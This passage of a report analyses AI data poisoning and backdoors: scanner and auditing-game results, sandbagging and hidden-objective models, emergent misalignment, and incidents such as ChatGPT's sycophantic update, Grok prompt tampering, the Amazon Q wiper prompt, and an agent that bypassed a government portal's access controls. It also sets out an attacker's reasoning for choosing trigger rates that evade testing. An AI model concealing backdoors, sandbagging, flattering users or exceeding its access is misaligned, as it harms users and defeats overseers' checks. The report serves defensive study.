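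The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings and collects whatever the model writes, which often includes poisoned examples with the trigger in them. Next, it picks out strings that keep recurring. It places each candidate string x in front of several ordinary prompts and calculates a score, which in simplified form is

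L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

A measures how much the model's processing of the prompt draws on x, and H measures how unpredictable the answer is. D is higher when the model's usual answer remains likely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. A real trigger tends to make A, H and D low, because the model more or less ignores the prompt and gives a narrow range of unusual answers. The scanner then takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any greatly changes what the model does.

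The team tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, or 88%, and five of six that produced insecure code. In the fixed-sentence test it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. Scanning a repository such as Hugging Face, which has over 2.5 million models, would require much stronger evidence of a low rate, since even a 1% rate would wrongly flag about 25,000 models.

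Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors on some of the same models. On versions of Llama-3.1-8B, their own scanner found 83% of the backdoors, and the earlier detectors found 77% and 42%. The earlier detectors did worse in these tests than in the papers that introduced them. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner might also do worse when other people test it on backdoors they made themselves.

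Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The final check also depended on the kind of backdoor. The team compared answers for similarity in one task and ran a program that looks for security flaws in the other. The method could struggle with a chatbot that wrongly vouches for one payment company's messages, because its answers would be varied and fluent, and someone would have to devise a suitable check.

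The team planted all its own backdoors by fine-tuning, which probably makes a model memorise the poison strongly. A model might memorise a few hundred poisoned documents less strongly if they were scattered among billions of others. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor set off by an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 samples of the model's unprompted text related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. The test did not use the full scanner, which prompts the model differently and analyses the text in several further steps, but the result suggests that triggers based on a topic or tone are less likely to appear in a model's output than fixed phrases.

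### Teams searching for a hidden objective

People can investigate a model more flexibly than a scanner can. In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automatic scoring used during its training, and not to admit doing so. Four teams then tried to discover this hidden objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

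The teams did not have equal access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. The exercise also used only one model, which was flawed, so it does not show how often the teams would have reported a problem in a clean model.

AI agents are much cheaper than teams of people and can repeat an exercise many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

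Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten guesses was correct. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that read the model's internal activity raised the success rate on some models and lowered it on others. Average success rates also varied with how the researchers had trained the behaviour in, from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest.

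One of the behaviours was much like a backdoor, in that the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it repeatedly wrote as users who worked at Anthropic. From this, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model had in effect leaked its training data, as the models in Microsoft's study did.

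AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested investigators on five models, three of them harmless. The other two sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse on tests than they could, unless a password appeared in the prompt. After 160 hours of work, the investigators had identified one of the sandbagging models and missed the other. They had also wrongly flagged all three harmless models, which had odd but innocent habits, as sandbagging. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

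The test was hard because an opposing team had built the models to mislead the investigators, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate. Still, the investigators wrongly flagged every harmless model, which is a serious failure and makes the three successes out of four in the earlier exercise less reassuring. If a provider delayed a release each time its investigators found something strange, it would soon start ignoring them.

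### Whether poison gives itself away

Testers could detect poisoning without finding the trigger if the poisoning also changed the model's behaviour in more obvious ways. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training causes broad bad behaviour, suggest that it sometimes does. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The models then began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving harmful advice or arguing that AI should rule over people. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026.

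An attacker who caused this by accident would probably be discovered quickly, because the model would say alarming things to all kinds of people. But Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote flawed code only when a trigger was present. Its wider misbehaviour also appeared mainly with the trigger, and the model otherwise seemed normal. This misbehaviour was therefore no help in finding the trigger, but it could help a tester who stumbled on it to notice the problem without being an expert in secure code, because the answers to everyday questions would be strange as well.

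*Conditional misalignment (2026)* argues that models can end up with hidden triggers nobody intended, because common ways of treating emergent misalignment can hide it instead of removing it, so that it appears only in certain contexts. A developer who noticed the problem and applied one of these treatments could then have a model that passes its tests but is still misaligned, as the developers of the sleeper agents did.

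Milder poison may not produce this side effect. A model trained to secretly insert security flaws may learn something general about how to behave, because the act is plainly malicious. A false statement about a product looks like any other fact. Alber's poisoned medical models still did well on standard tests.

Fine-tuning can leave traces inside a model even when its answers look normal. Julian Minder and others, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, compared a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. An AI agent could infer the subject of the training much more accurately from the differences than by asking the model questions. A firm that had downloaded a modified version of a well-known model could use this method by comparing it with the original. The method would be less useful against poison in pretraining, where no clean earlier version exists.

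### Who can check

A provider has more evidence to examine than anyone else, because it can read the model's weights and activations, search the training data, and monitor the model in use. It can also combine these methods. For example, if a scanner found a suspicious phrase, the provider could search for it in the training data and find out who had published it. But the published tests of Microsoft's scanner only cover models with up to 14 billion weights, far fewer than the largest commercial models have. And if an employee planted the backdoor, the provider may be relying on that person, or on close colleagues, to look for it.

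An outside evaluator avoids that conflict but can do only as much as the provider allows. Access to a chat window is much less useful than access to the weights and training data, as the team that failed in the 2025 exercise found. Open-weight models have an advantage over hosted ones because anyone can scan them, including the firms that use them. But their developers often keep the training data private, so outside evaluators can't use the kind of evidence that helped the successful teams most.

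A customer of a hosted chatbot usually sees only its answers, and so can't use Microsoft's scanner or the probes. The signature backdoor shows that, in the worst case, no number of questions would reveal a backdoor. In AuditBench, the investigator that could only chat found the hidden behaviour about a third of the time, even though some of the behaviours showed up in almost any conversation.

However, a customer can test the chatbot on questions from its own business, where a trigger may be more common. A payment company that comes up in one prompt in a million across the whole service might come up in one in a hundred at a particular bank. If any mention of the company set off the backdoor, about 300 randomly chosen questions from the bank's records would have a 95% chance of including at least one that mentions it. The bank could also ask the payment company which messages were genuine,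 so it would know when an answer was wrong. The bank would have to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model, and providers don't always announce their changes.

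## How corrupted answers would cause harm

A backdoor that passes every test causes harm only when a person or program acts on a corrupted answer. This could happen in four main ways: a person follows false advice, a firm ships insecure code, private data reaches the attacker, or an AI agent does something destructive. Each requires further steps after the answer appears, and a check at any step could prevent the harm. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from prompt injection and ordinary scams. It still applies to poisoning, because a false answer affects someone who believes it in the same way whether the chatbot learned it in training or found it on a web page.

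### Following false advice

False advice causes harm only if a user believes it and acts on it before anything corrects them. Scammers have already got users to do this with fake telephone numbers. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, published in September 2026, describes a campaign that fills websites with fake customer-service numbers for well-known brands. Someone who asks a chatbot how to cancel a flight may get one of these numbers and reach a call centre that charges far more than the airline would. Researchers detected attacks aimed at 374 brands. ilSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* cautions that this is a security company's own count and that the campaign's full extent is unknown. The count also does not show how many people called the fake numbers.

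A caller could avoid the scam by looking up the number on the airline's own website, but the chatbot companies offered less help. Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers fell outside its reward programme for security flaws, and OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible" because answers vary from one query to the next. A backdoor would make bad answers even harder to reproduce. Customers who complained would probably reword their question and leave out the trigger, so the provider would get a good answer when it checked.

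Some scammers look for people who are unlikely to check what they are told. According to Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud*, one campaign targets people who want to report fraud, because they are in a hurry and more willing to give their login details to a supposed support agent.

Bad advice can also lead people to install malicious software. Microsoft (2026) found a campaign in which chatbots, asked where to download common utility programs, gave links to attackers' sites. The downloads used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft based the connection with chatbots on observed patterns and correlated data, according to Help Net Security's *AI chatbot recommendations lure users to cryptojacking malware sites*. In another campaign, criminals built malicious Custom GPTs, user-made versions of ChatGPT hosted on its real website, that sent people to a page with instructions to paste a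 command into Windows. ConsumerAffairs' *Fake ChatGPT scam uses trusted websites to trick users into installing malware* reports that the security company Huntress investigated at least 40 incidents linked to the campaign and confirmed that two infections had started with a Custom GPT.

None of this shows how often people follow a chatbot's advice. Globes reports that 92% of users accept AI answers without checking them, but it names no study. A useful study would have to measure what people do after reading an answer, not just whether they believe it. Experiments on persuasion would help only partly, because a poisoned chatbot might state a false fact in passing rather than argue for it.

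Professionals with many colleagues to consult also sometimes rely on chatbots. CNN reported that in spring 2026 a false AI-assisted intelligence report almost led the US military to board a Chinese ship supposedly carrying nuclear components. A military analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and there was no suggestion that anyone had tampered with the chatbot.

### Shipping insecure code

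A security flaw in code written by a poisoned model causes harm only if a developer accepts the code, the firm releases it with the flaw still there, and somebody exploits it. An attacker who planted the flaw knows what to look for but may not know which firms have it. A second programmer or an automated scanner might catch the flaw before release. After release, the firm can limit what the program is allowed to do, so that an attacker who exploits the flaw gains less.

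Firms already ship a lot of code written by AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The figure is two years old, and a company that makes its own AI models is hardly typical, but it suggests how much a firm can come to depend on AI for its code. If the amount of code grows faster than the number of people who review it, each change will probably get less attention.

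Firms can also use AI to review code. If the same poisoned model writes and reviews the code, the review isn't an independent check. A model from another developer would be safer, provided the two were not trained on the same poisoned pages.

### Leaking data

A chatbot leaks a firm's secret only when it reveals the secret to someone who isn't allowed to see it. To do this, the model needs access to private information and a way to get it to an outsider, such as an email or a web request. The outsider could also be a customer of the same product who knows the trigger. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor, which makes a model repeat a private prompt and survived post-training, would suit that kind of attack.

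The security company Radware found a way to extract data from ChatGPT without the user clicking anything. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how attackers could have done this through the chatbot's memory and its connections to other services. OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025. The OECD page also reports that thefts had already occurred, but that summary was written by software and is weak evidence for such a serious claim.

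Firms can restrict which files a model reads and block it from contacting unapproved addresses. These measures don't depend on knowing why the model misbehaves, so they would work against an undiscovered backdoor.

False information can also persist in an assistant's memory without any change to the model's weights. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* explains that an entry planted through a web page or email can influence a conversation weeks later, for example one about which supplier to use. An expert quoted there says that mostly researchers have demonstrated the technique so far. Marketers seem to have started using it before most criminals. According to TechNadu's *Poisoning of AI Buttons for Recommendations Rise as Attackers Hide Instructions*, Microsoft found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies behind buttons that offer to summarise a page. Although it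 is called poisoning, this is a form of injection, and each planted entry affects one user's assistant.

### Acting through an agent

A corrupted answer may cause harm even if nobody believes it when an agent can act on it directly. The harm depends on which commands the agent runs without asking and what its account is allowed to do. A firm can limit the harm by requiring a person to approve risky commands, giving the agent few permissions and keeping backups.

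Approval steps can have gaps. In October 2025, AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that two of its coding tools could run certain commands without confirmation, so an attacker could misuse them by hiding text in a malicious file. The user first had to open a chat session and deliberately access the file. In some cases, invisible characters could disguise the commands, so even a careful user might not have noticed anything wrong.

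Agents have also overstepped their limits without any reported poisoning. The *AI Security Incident Tracker*, maintained by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists an OpenAI agent that bypassed access controls on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It retrieved non-public totals but no patient records, and notification took 84 days. The tracker also lists Google's Gemini, which entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. Controls that failed in these cases would probably also fail to stop a poisoned model.

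### Four changes to live products

At least four times in 2025, a single central change altered a widely used AI product. None of these cases involved poisoned training data, but they give some idea of how quickly people notice such a change and a company can reverse it.

| Incident | Cause | Possible reach | Time until noticed | Time until reversed | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, April | Model update with unintended effects | 500 million users | 3 days from start of rollout | About 5 days | Flattering and sometimes dangerous replies |
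| Grok, May | Unauthorised edit to the system prompt | Users of Grok on X | Same day | Same day | Irrelevant political replies |
| Grok, July | Code update that restored old instructions | Users of Grok on X | By the next morning | 16 hours | Antisemitic replies |
| Amazon Q, July | Intruder's instructions in a software release | Some of more than 964,000 installations | Up to 6 days | About a week, if the user updated | None, according to AWS |

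#### ChatGPT

The ChatGPT update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) gives a figure of 500 million users, which is ChatGPT's total at the time, not the number who got bad replies. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* quotes an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating the user's hunger.

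OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came to be released. The model did well on the company's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. By Sunday 27 April something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took around 24 hours.

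OpenAI suspects that several changes together caused the problem. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tended to favour agreeable answers. Ratings also give outsiders some influence over training, so an attacker with many accounts could try to upvote a particular kind of answer. Nobody has reported such an attack on ChatGPT, and OpenAI might notice the coordinated ratings.

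#### Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on his social network, X. On 14 May 2025 it began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a question about a baseball player's salary. xAI said someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI's promise to stop employees from editing the prompt without review suggests that an insider did the tampering. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that the replies continued for a few hours. People noticed quickly because the subject was so out of place. An edit that slanted Grok's answers only when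 someone asked about South Africa could have lasted much longer.

Less than eight weeks later, xAI had another failure when Grok echoed extremist posts and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports the company's explanation that an update on the night of 7 July had restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and one not to fear offending people. xAI found the cause by testing which instructions produced the bad replies. A provider can't do this as easily with poisoned training data, because testing the effect of removing a document may mean retraining the model.

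US lawmakers asked xAI what checks it had added after May and whether tests before the updates had shown any warning signs (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). Extra review of prompt edits might not have helped with the second failure, in July, since xAI attributed it to a change in the code.

#### Amazon Q

Amazon Q is a coding assistant that can run commands on a programmer's computer. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), a hacker submitted a change to its public source code on 13 July 2025, and version 1.84.0, released four days later, contained the hacker's "wiper" prompt, which told the assistant to delete things. The hacker claimed to have received administrator credentials "on a silver platter". AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio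 Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an access token with wider permissions than it needed, which may be the same mistake.

The malicious code reached customers but could not run because of a syntax error. AWS published its first notice on 23 July. BeyondMachines' *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* reports that the hacker had gone to the press to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater". If the hacker had not done so, the code might have gone unnoticed for longer. AWS withdrew the bad version, but customers who already had it needed to install the replacement themselves.

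An attacker trying to stay hidden could probably avoid discovery for longer than in these cases. Grok's replies were public and outrageous, ChatGPT's new manner affected ordinary conversations, and the Amazon Q hacker wanted attention. Any list of known cases also leaves out quiet changes that nobody has discovered.

### No confirmed case of poisoning

As of early October 2026, no provider or independent investigator had publicly confirmed that a widely used chatbot gave malicious answers because of poisoned training data. Several cases are similar enough to be mistaken for confirmed examples.

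Researchers at Gothenburg University in Sweden invented a condition called bixonimania and published fake papers about it online. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) names ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the chatbots that treated it as real. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* explains that people who asked about sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time might have been told they had it. This shows that false medical papers can influence widely used chatbots, as Alber's experiment showed for models trained for the purpose. But, as with the Pravda network, the answers alone don't show whether the chatbots had learned the claim in training or found it by searching the web. The researchers also intended only to test the chatbots, not to harm patients.

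Governments have also tried to influence chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is my chatbot poisoned by disinformation?*, published in October 2026, describes a fake American think tank whose website produced more than half a million words in nine days. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm created the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The Guardian reported that the aim was to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. Developers discard much of what they crawl, so the column overstates the risk when it argues that whatever a chatbot takes in permanently becomes part of its training data. The case shows an intention to influence chatbots, but it doesn't show that any model learned from the site.

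The absence of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that poisoning hasn't happened, because chatbots give false answers often enough to hide a few deliberate ones. NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots gave false claims in 35% of its tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier (Cimpanu, 2025, *AI chatbot disinformation doubles in a year*). Investigators would have to notice a pattern among these errors and then trace it to a source. On the other hand, criminals have an easier option than poisoning. A scammer who plants a fake number on a web page can profit as soon as a chatbot finds it, while poisoning means waiting for a new model and hoping it learned the number.

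### Reach against concealment

An attacker who did poison a model would have to decide how common to make the trigger. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion conversations a week, the trigger appears in one of every 100,000, and one user in ten acts on the corrupted answer. These rates are invented. The number of harmful acts a week would be

1,200,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/10 = 1,200

Only the trigger rate varies in the table. The figures are based on the assumptions that one in 1,000 people who get a corrupted answer reports it and that testers try 10,000 random prompts before release.

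| Trigger appears in | Harmful acts a week | Reports a week | Chance that the tests include the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 conversations | 120,000 | 1,200 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,200 | 12 | About 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 12 | About 1 every 8 weeks | 0.1% |

The most common trigger would come up about ten times in testing. If testing still missed it, the provider would receive 1,200 reports a week, which would be hard to ignore, but it would need time to respond. If it took about five days, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update, users would carry out roughly 86,000 harmful acts before the response. If it took 16 hours, as xAI did in July, they would carry out about 11,000.

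The middle trigger would produce only 12 reports a week, which a provider could easily miss among ordinary complaints. Over six months it would cause about 31,000 harmful acts, compared with about 310 for the rarest trigger. If testers recognise every corrupted answer they see, multiplying each trigger's total by its chance of getting through the tests gives about 4 expected harmful acts for the common trigger (assuming a five-day response), 28,000 for the middle one and 310 for the rare one. The attacker would therefore prefer the middle trigger.

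That result depends heavily on whether testers recognise the bad answers. OpenAI's testers encountered the sycophantic behaviour without any special trigger, and the company still released the model. If testers miss the bad answers, a common trigger becomes the attacker's most damaging choice, even when the provider rolls the model back within a week.

The share of answers acted on would also vary. It could be close to zero for a strange medical claim that a pharmacist would question. It could be close to one for an agent that carries out its own answers, which would raise the 1,200 acts a week to about 12,000. An act could be as minor as a wasted phone call or as serious as a payment to a thief.

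### A few valuable targets

An attacker who wants a single large result doesn't need many harmful acts. Suppose the trigger is the name of one company's internal project and appears in one in a billion conversations. Over six months, about 31 conversations would contain it, and users would act on about three of the answers. That could be enough if one of those answers led a user to approve a very large payment or add a flaw to important software. AISLE's backdoor for the Linux kernel shows that a trigger can be this selective, at least when the attacker controls the fine-tuning. The SolarWinds attackers also ignored nearly all the networks they could have entered.

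This kind of attack would be very hard to find by testing the model on random prompts, and it would produce almost no complaints. But the attacker would have to know which model the target uses and guess months in advance which words its employees will type. Large payments often need a second approval, and important code usually gets more than one reviewer. The target's own test questions are also the most likely of any firm's to contain the trigger.

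An attack with a narrow trigger can therefore cause serious harm without wide reach, but one firm would bear most of the loss. The harm would spread to many other firms only if that firm supplied something they all used, such as the kernel.

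## Why many firms could be hit at once

Thousands of firms can share a widely used model. If its weights contain a backdoor, the attacker doesn't have to find a supplier that connects the victims, because they all use the model. How many firms would lose money at once depends on the structure of the market for models and on how similarly firms use them.

### Concentration, shared dependence and substitutability

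Warnings about AI suppliers often conflate three things. Concentration means a few suppliers make most of the sales. Shared dependence means many firms rely on the same component. Substitutability is how quickly and cheaply a firm can replace a component that fails.

Firms in a concentrated market don't always depend heavily on the same systems. If three companies sold nearly all the world's chatbots but trained a separate model for each customer, on that customer's own data, a poisoned model would hurt one firm. Hundreds of competing vendors, however, can all depend on the same free software. WiredGov's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026) describes the "Shai-Hulud" attack of 2025, in which attackers compromised a handful of widely used code packages and reached up to 25,000 projects.

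How easily firms can replace a service is a separate matter from how many of them use it. Thousands of firms might share a translation service that any of them could replace in an afternoon. A hospital might depend on an irreplaceable scheduling program that nobody else uses, so a failure would be serious but hurt only that hospital. Ease of replacement determines much of the damage from an outage, but it doesn't help with a corrupted answer until somebody notices that the answer is wrong.

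### How many firms use how few models

Most of the available figures come from companies with a commercial interest in AI or in the data. Menlo Ventures (2025), which surveyed 150 technical decision-makers, is a venture capital firm that has invested substantially in Anthropic (TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market*, 2025). The venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, published *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. Its survey covered 100 chief information officers at very large companies, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for businesses, counts how many of its US customers pay each AI provider, and gives figures for August 2026 in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

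| Measured by | Date | What the figures count | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Mid-2025 | Share of business use in live products | 32% | 25% |
| a16z | December 2025 | Share of large companies using it in live products | 44% | Not given here |
| a16z | December 2025 | Share of large companies' spending on models | Not given here | 56% |
| Ramp | August 2026 | Share of businesses that pay the provider | 43.8% | 39.8% |

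In surveys by the investors Menlo and a16z, the company each had invested in came out ahead. That is a good reason not to rely on either ranking, though it may be a coincidence, since Menlo ranked providers by use and a16z by spending. Both surveys show that a handful of companies supply most of the market.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share and adding up the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. Menlo put Google at 20%, Meta's Llama at 9% and DeepSeek at 1%, so the index for mid-2025 is at least

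32² + 25² + 20² + 9² + 1² = 2,131

US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, is above 1,800. On Menlo's figures, OpenAI had 50% of the market at the end of 2023, which alone contributes 2,500. Concentration fell over those two years, but shared dependence may well have risen because many more firms began using AI.

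Ramp's figures allow a rough estimate of how many firms use both leading providers. Ramp reports that 6.4% of the businesses that spend on AI, or 3.6% of all businesses, paid for open-source models, which implies that about 56% of all businesses in its data paid for some AI. The shares of all businesses that paid Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 83.6%, so at least 27% must have paid both, or nearly half of those that paid for any AI. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian put the overlap at 16% earlier in 2026 and 8% a year before that. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that the company changed how it tracks vendors, which may explain part of the increase.

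Ramp's data shows which AI providers a firm pays, but not how the firm uses them, so a company with one chatbot subscription counts the same as a bank whose help desk runs on the model. Ramp reports that the top 1% of firms, ranked by AI spending per employee, account for the vast majority of the providers' business revenue. Its data also comes mostly from the US, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes, and would miss a firm that runs a free model on its own machines. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives a similar figure, with more than half of businesses paying for AI in September, but it appears to use Ramp's data too.

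### The same model under two names

A firm may not know that two of its suppliers rely on the same model. Suppose a bank buys its help desk from one vendor and its fraud screening from another, and both vendors use the same hosted model. The bank appears to have spread its risk across two vendors, but a backdoor in the model could make the help desk tell a customer that a forged message is genuine and make the fraud screen approve the payment that follows.

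In November 2026, the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen published a study called *The AI Resilience Challenge*. It distinguishes two ways losses can spread, according to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026). In the first, firms rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so a single disruption hits many of them. In the second, firms use systems from different suppliers, but those systems learned from similar data or make decisions in similar ways. The second kind may appear only as similar complaints, claims and lawsuits at firms with no apparent connection, without one obvious failure.

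The study is based on 50 interviews held between July and September 2026. Zurich commissioned it, according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*, and 36 of the interviewees were Zurich managers. It is useful for understanding what worries an insurer, but interviews can't measure how often different AI systems fail together.

Moneycab also reports the study's conclusion that using several AI providers gives firms a false sense of security, but whether it does depends on the attack. If an intruder alters the weights of one provider's model, a firm can protect itself by comparing that model's answers with those of a model from a different developer. This may help much less if several developers have copied the same poisoned web pages.

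According to the Kommersant column *Разные ИИ-сервисы могут совершать одинаковые ошибки* by Леви, the study advises firms to find out which models their vendors use, and whether they could reverse a decision, replace a service or turn it off without stopping important work. Identifying the models can be difficult because a vendor can change the model behind its product after signing the contract.

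The reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics reached a similar view after examining the risks that 91 of the Fortune 100 companies disclose in their reports. They found 24% more links between those risks than in 2019 (Moneycab's *Stärker verknüpfte Risiken*). A Swiss Re executive said that a company can look well diversified even when its suppliers, technology and customers use the same infrastructure. The 24% figure is based on what companies write about risk, so some of the increase may reflect more careful reporting.

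### How often different models make the same mistake

When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the first formal account, in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each firm and still leave everybody worse off than separate, less accurate judgements would, because firms that share a rule make the same mistakes. Later researchers proposed that models built from the same parts would also tend to fail on the same cases.

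*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average pair agreed in 60% of these cases. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, where questions usually had ten possible answers, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance.

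Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for those similarities. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. There could be a hidden dependence between them, but only the companies could confirm that.

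The comparison with chance probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Exam writers include wrong answers that look right, and students who have never met choose the same ones. Some of the questions may also be faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on each of six others. The paper attributes some of this agreement to flaws in the test.

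Still, the pattern appears in newer work on a specialised subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, whereas the best single model was right on 90.5%. The weaker models in the vote could account for part of that gap, but trusting the majority answer was clearly a poor check.

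Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been too weak for any sensible recruiter to interview, so the 20% does not measure error alone.

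These studies concern ordinary mistakes, not planted backdoors. A backdoor in one developer's model would not appear in another's unless the same poison had reached both. Shared mistakes suggest that developers train their models on similar material, so poisoned web pages could reach several of them, but each developer filters and mixes its data differently. Poison could also spread when one model is trained on text that another wrote. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that exploitable flaws in a large model could pass to every model trained on its output.

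There is also evidence that people who use the same AI do not all produce the same work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studied code from Kaggle, a site that runs data-science contests. AI assistants seemed to standardise style and implementation, including by spreading the use of 42 as the "seed", an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. But the broader approaches to each problem remained diverse. This is only partly reassuring for security, because flaws are often in a few lines of implementation rather than in the general plan.

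Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than many scholars suppose. In one of their examples, 100 people apply for 90 jobs. Ten end up without work whether or not the employers share an algorithm, so sharing one doesn't exclude more people overall. They take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm wastes the information that several different ones would provide.

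The argument about jobs doesn't apply to poisoning, because the number of losses isn't fixed. When a poisoned model makes one firm pay a forged invoice, that doesn't spare any other firm. But the argument that a single algorithm makes bad outcomes easier to trace and correct does apply, since a provider that finds a backdoor in a shared model can protect all of its customers by replacing that model.

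### What a shared cause does to the total

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each of 10,000 firms has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million because of a corrupted AI product. On average, 100 firms a year would lose a total of $100 million, whether or not the losses are related.

What changes is how far a given year strays from the average. Let S be the number of firms that suffer a loss, n the number of firms, σ² the variance for one firm and ρ the correlation between any two. Then

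Var(S) = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For a 1% chance, σ² is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If the firms' losses are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is 99. The standard deviation, its square root, is about 10 firms, or $10 million. Total losses would fall between $90 million and $110 million in most years, and would exceed $130 million less than once in 500 years.

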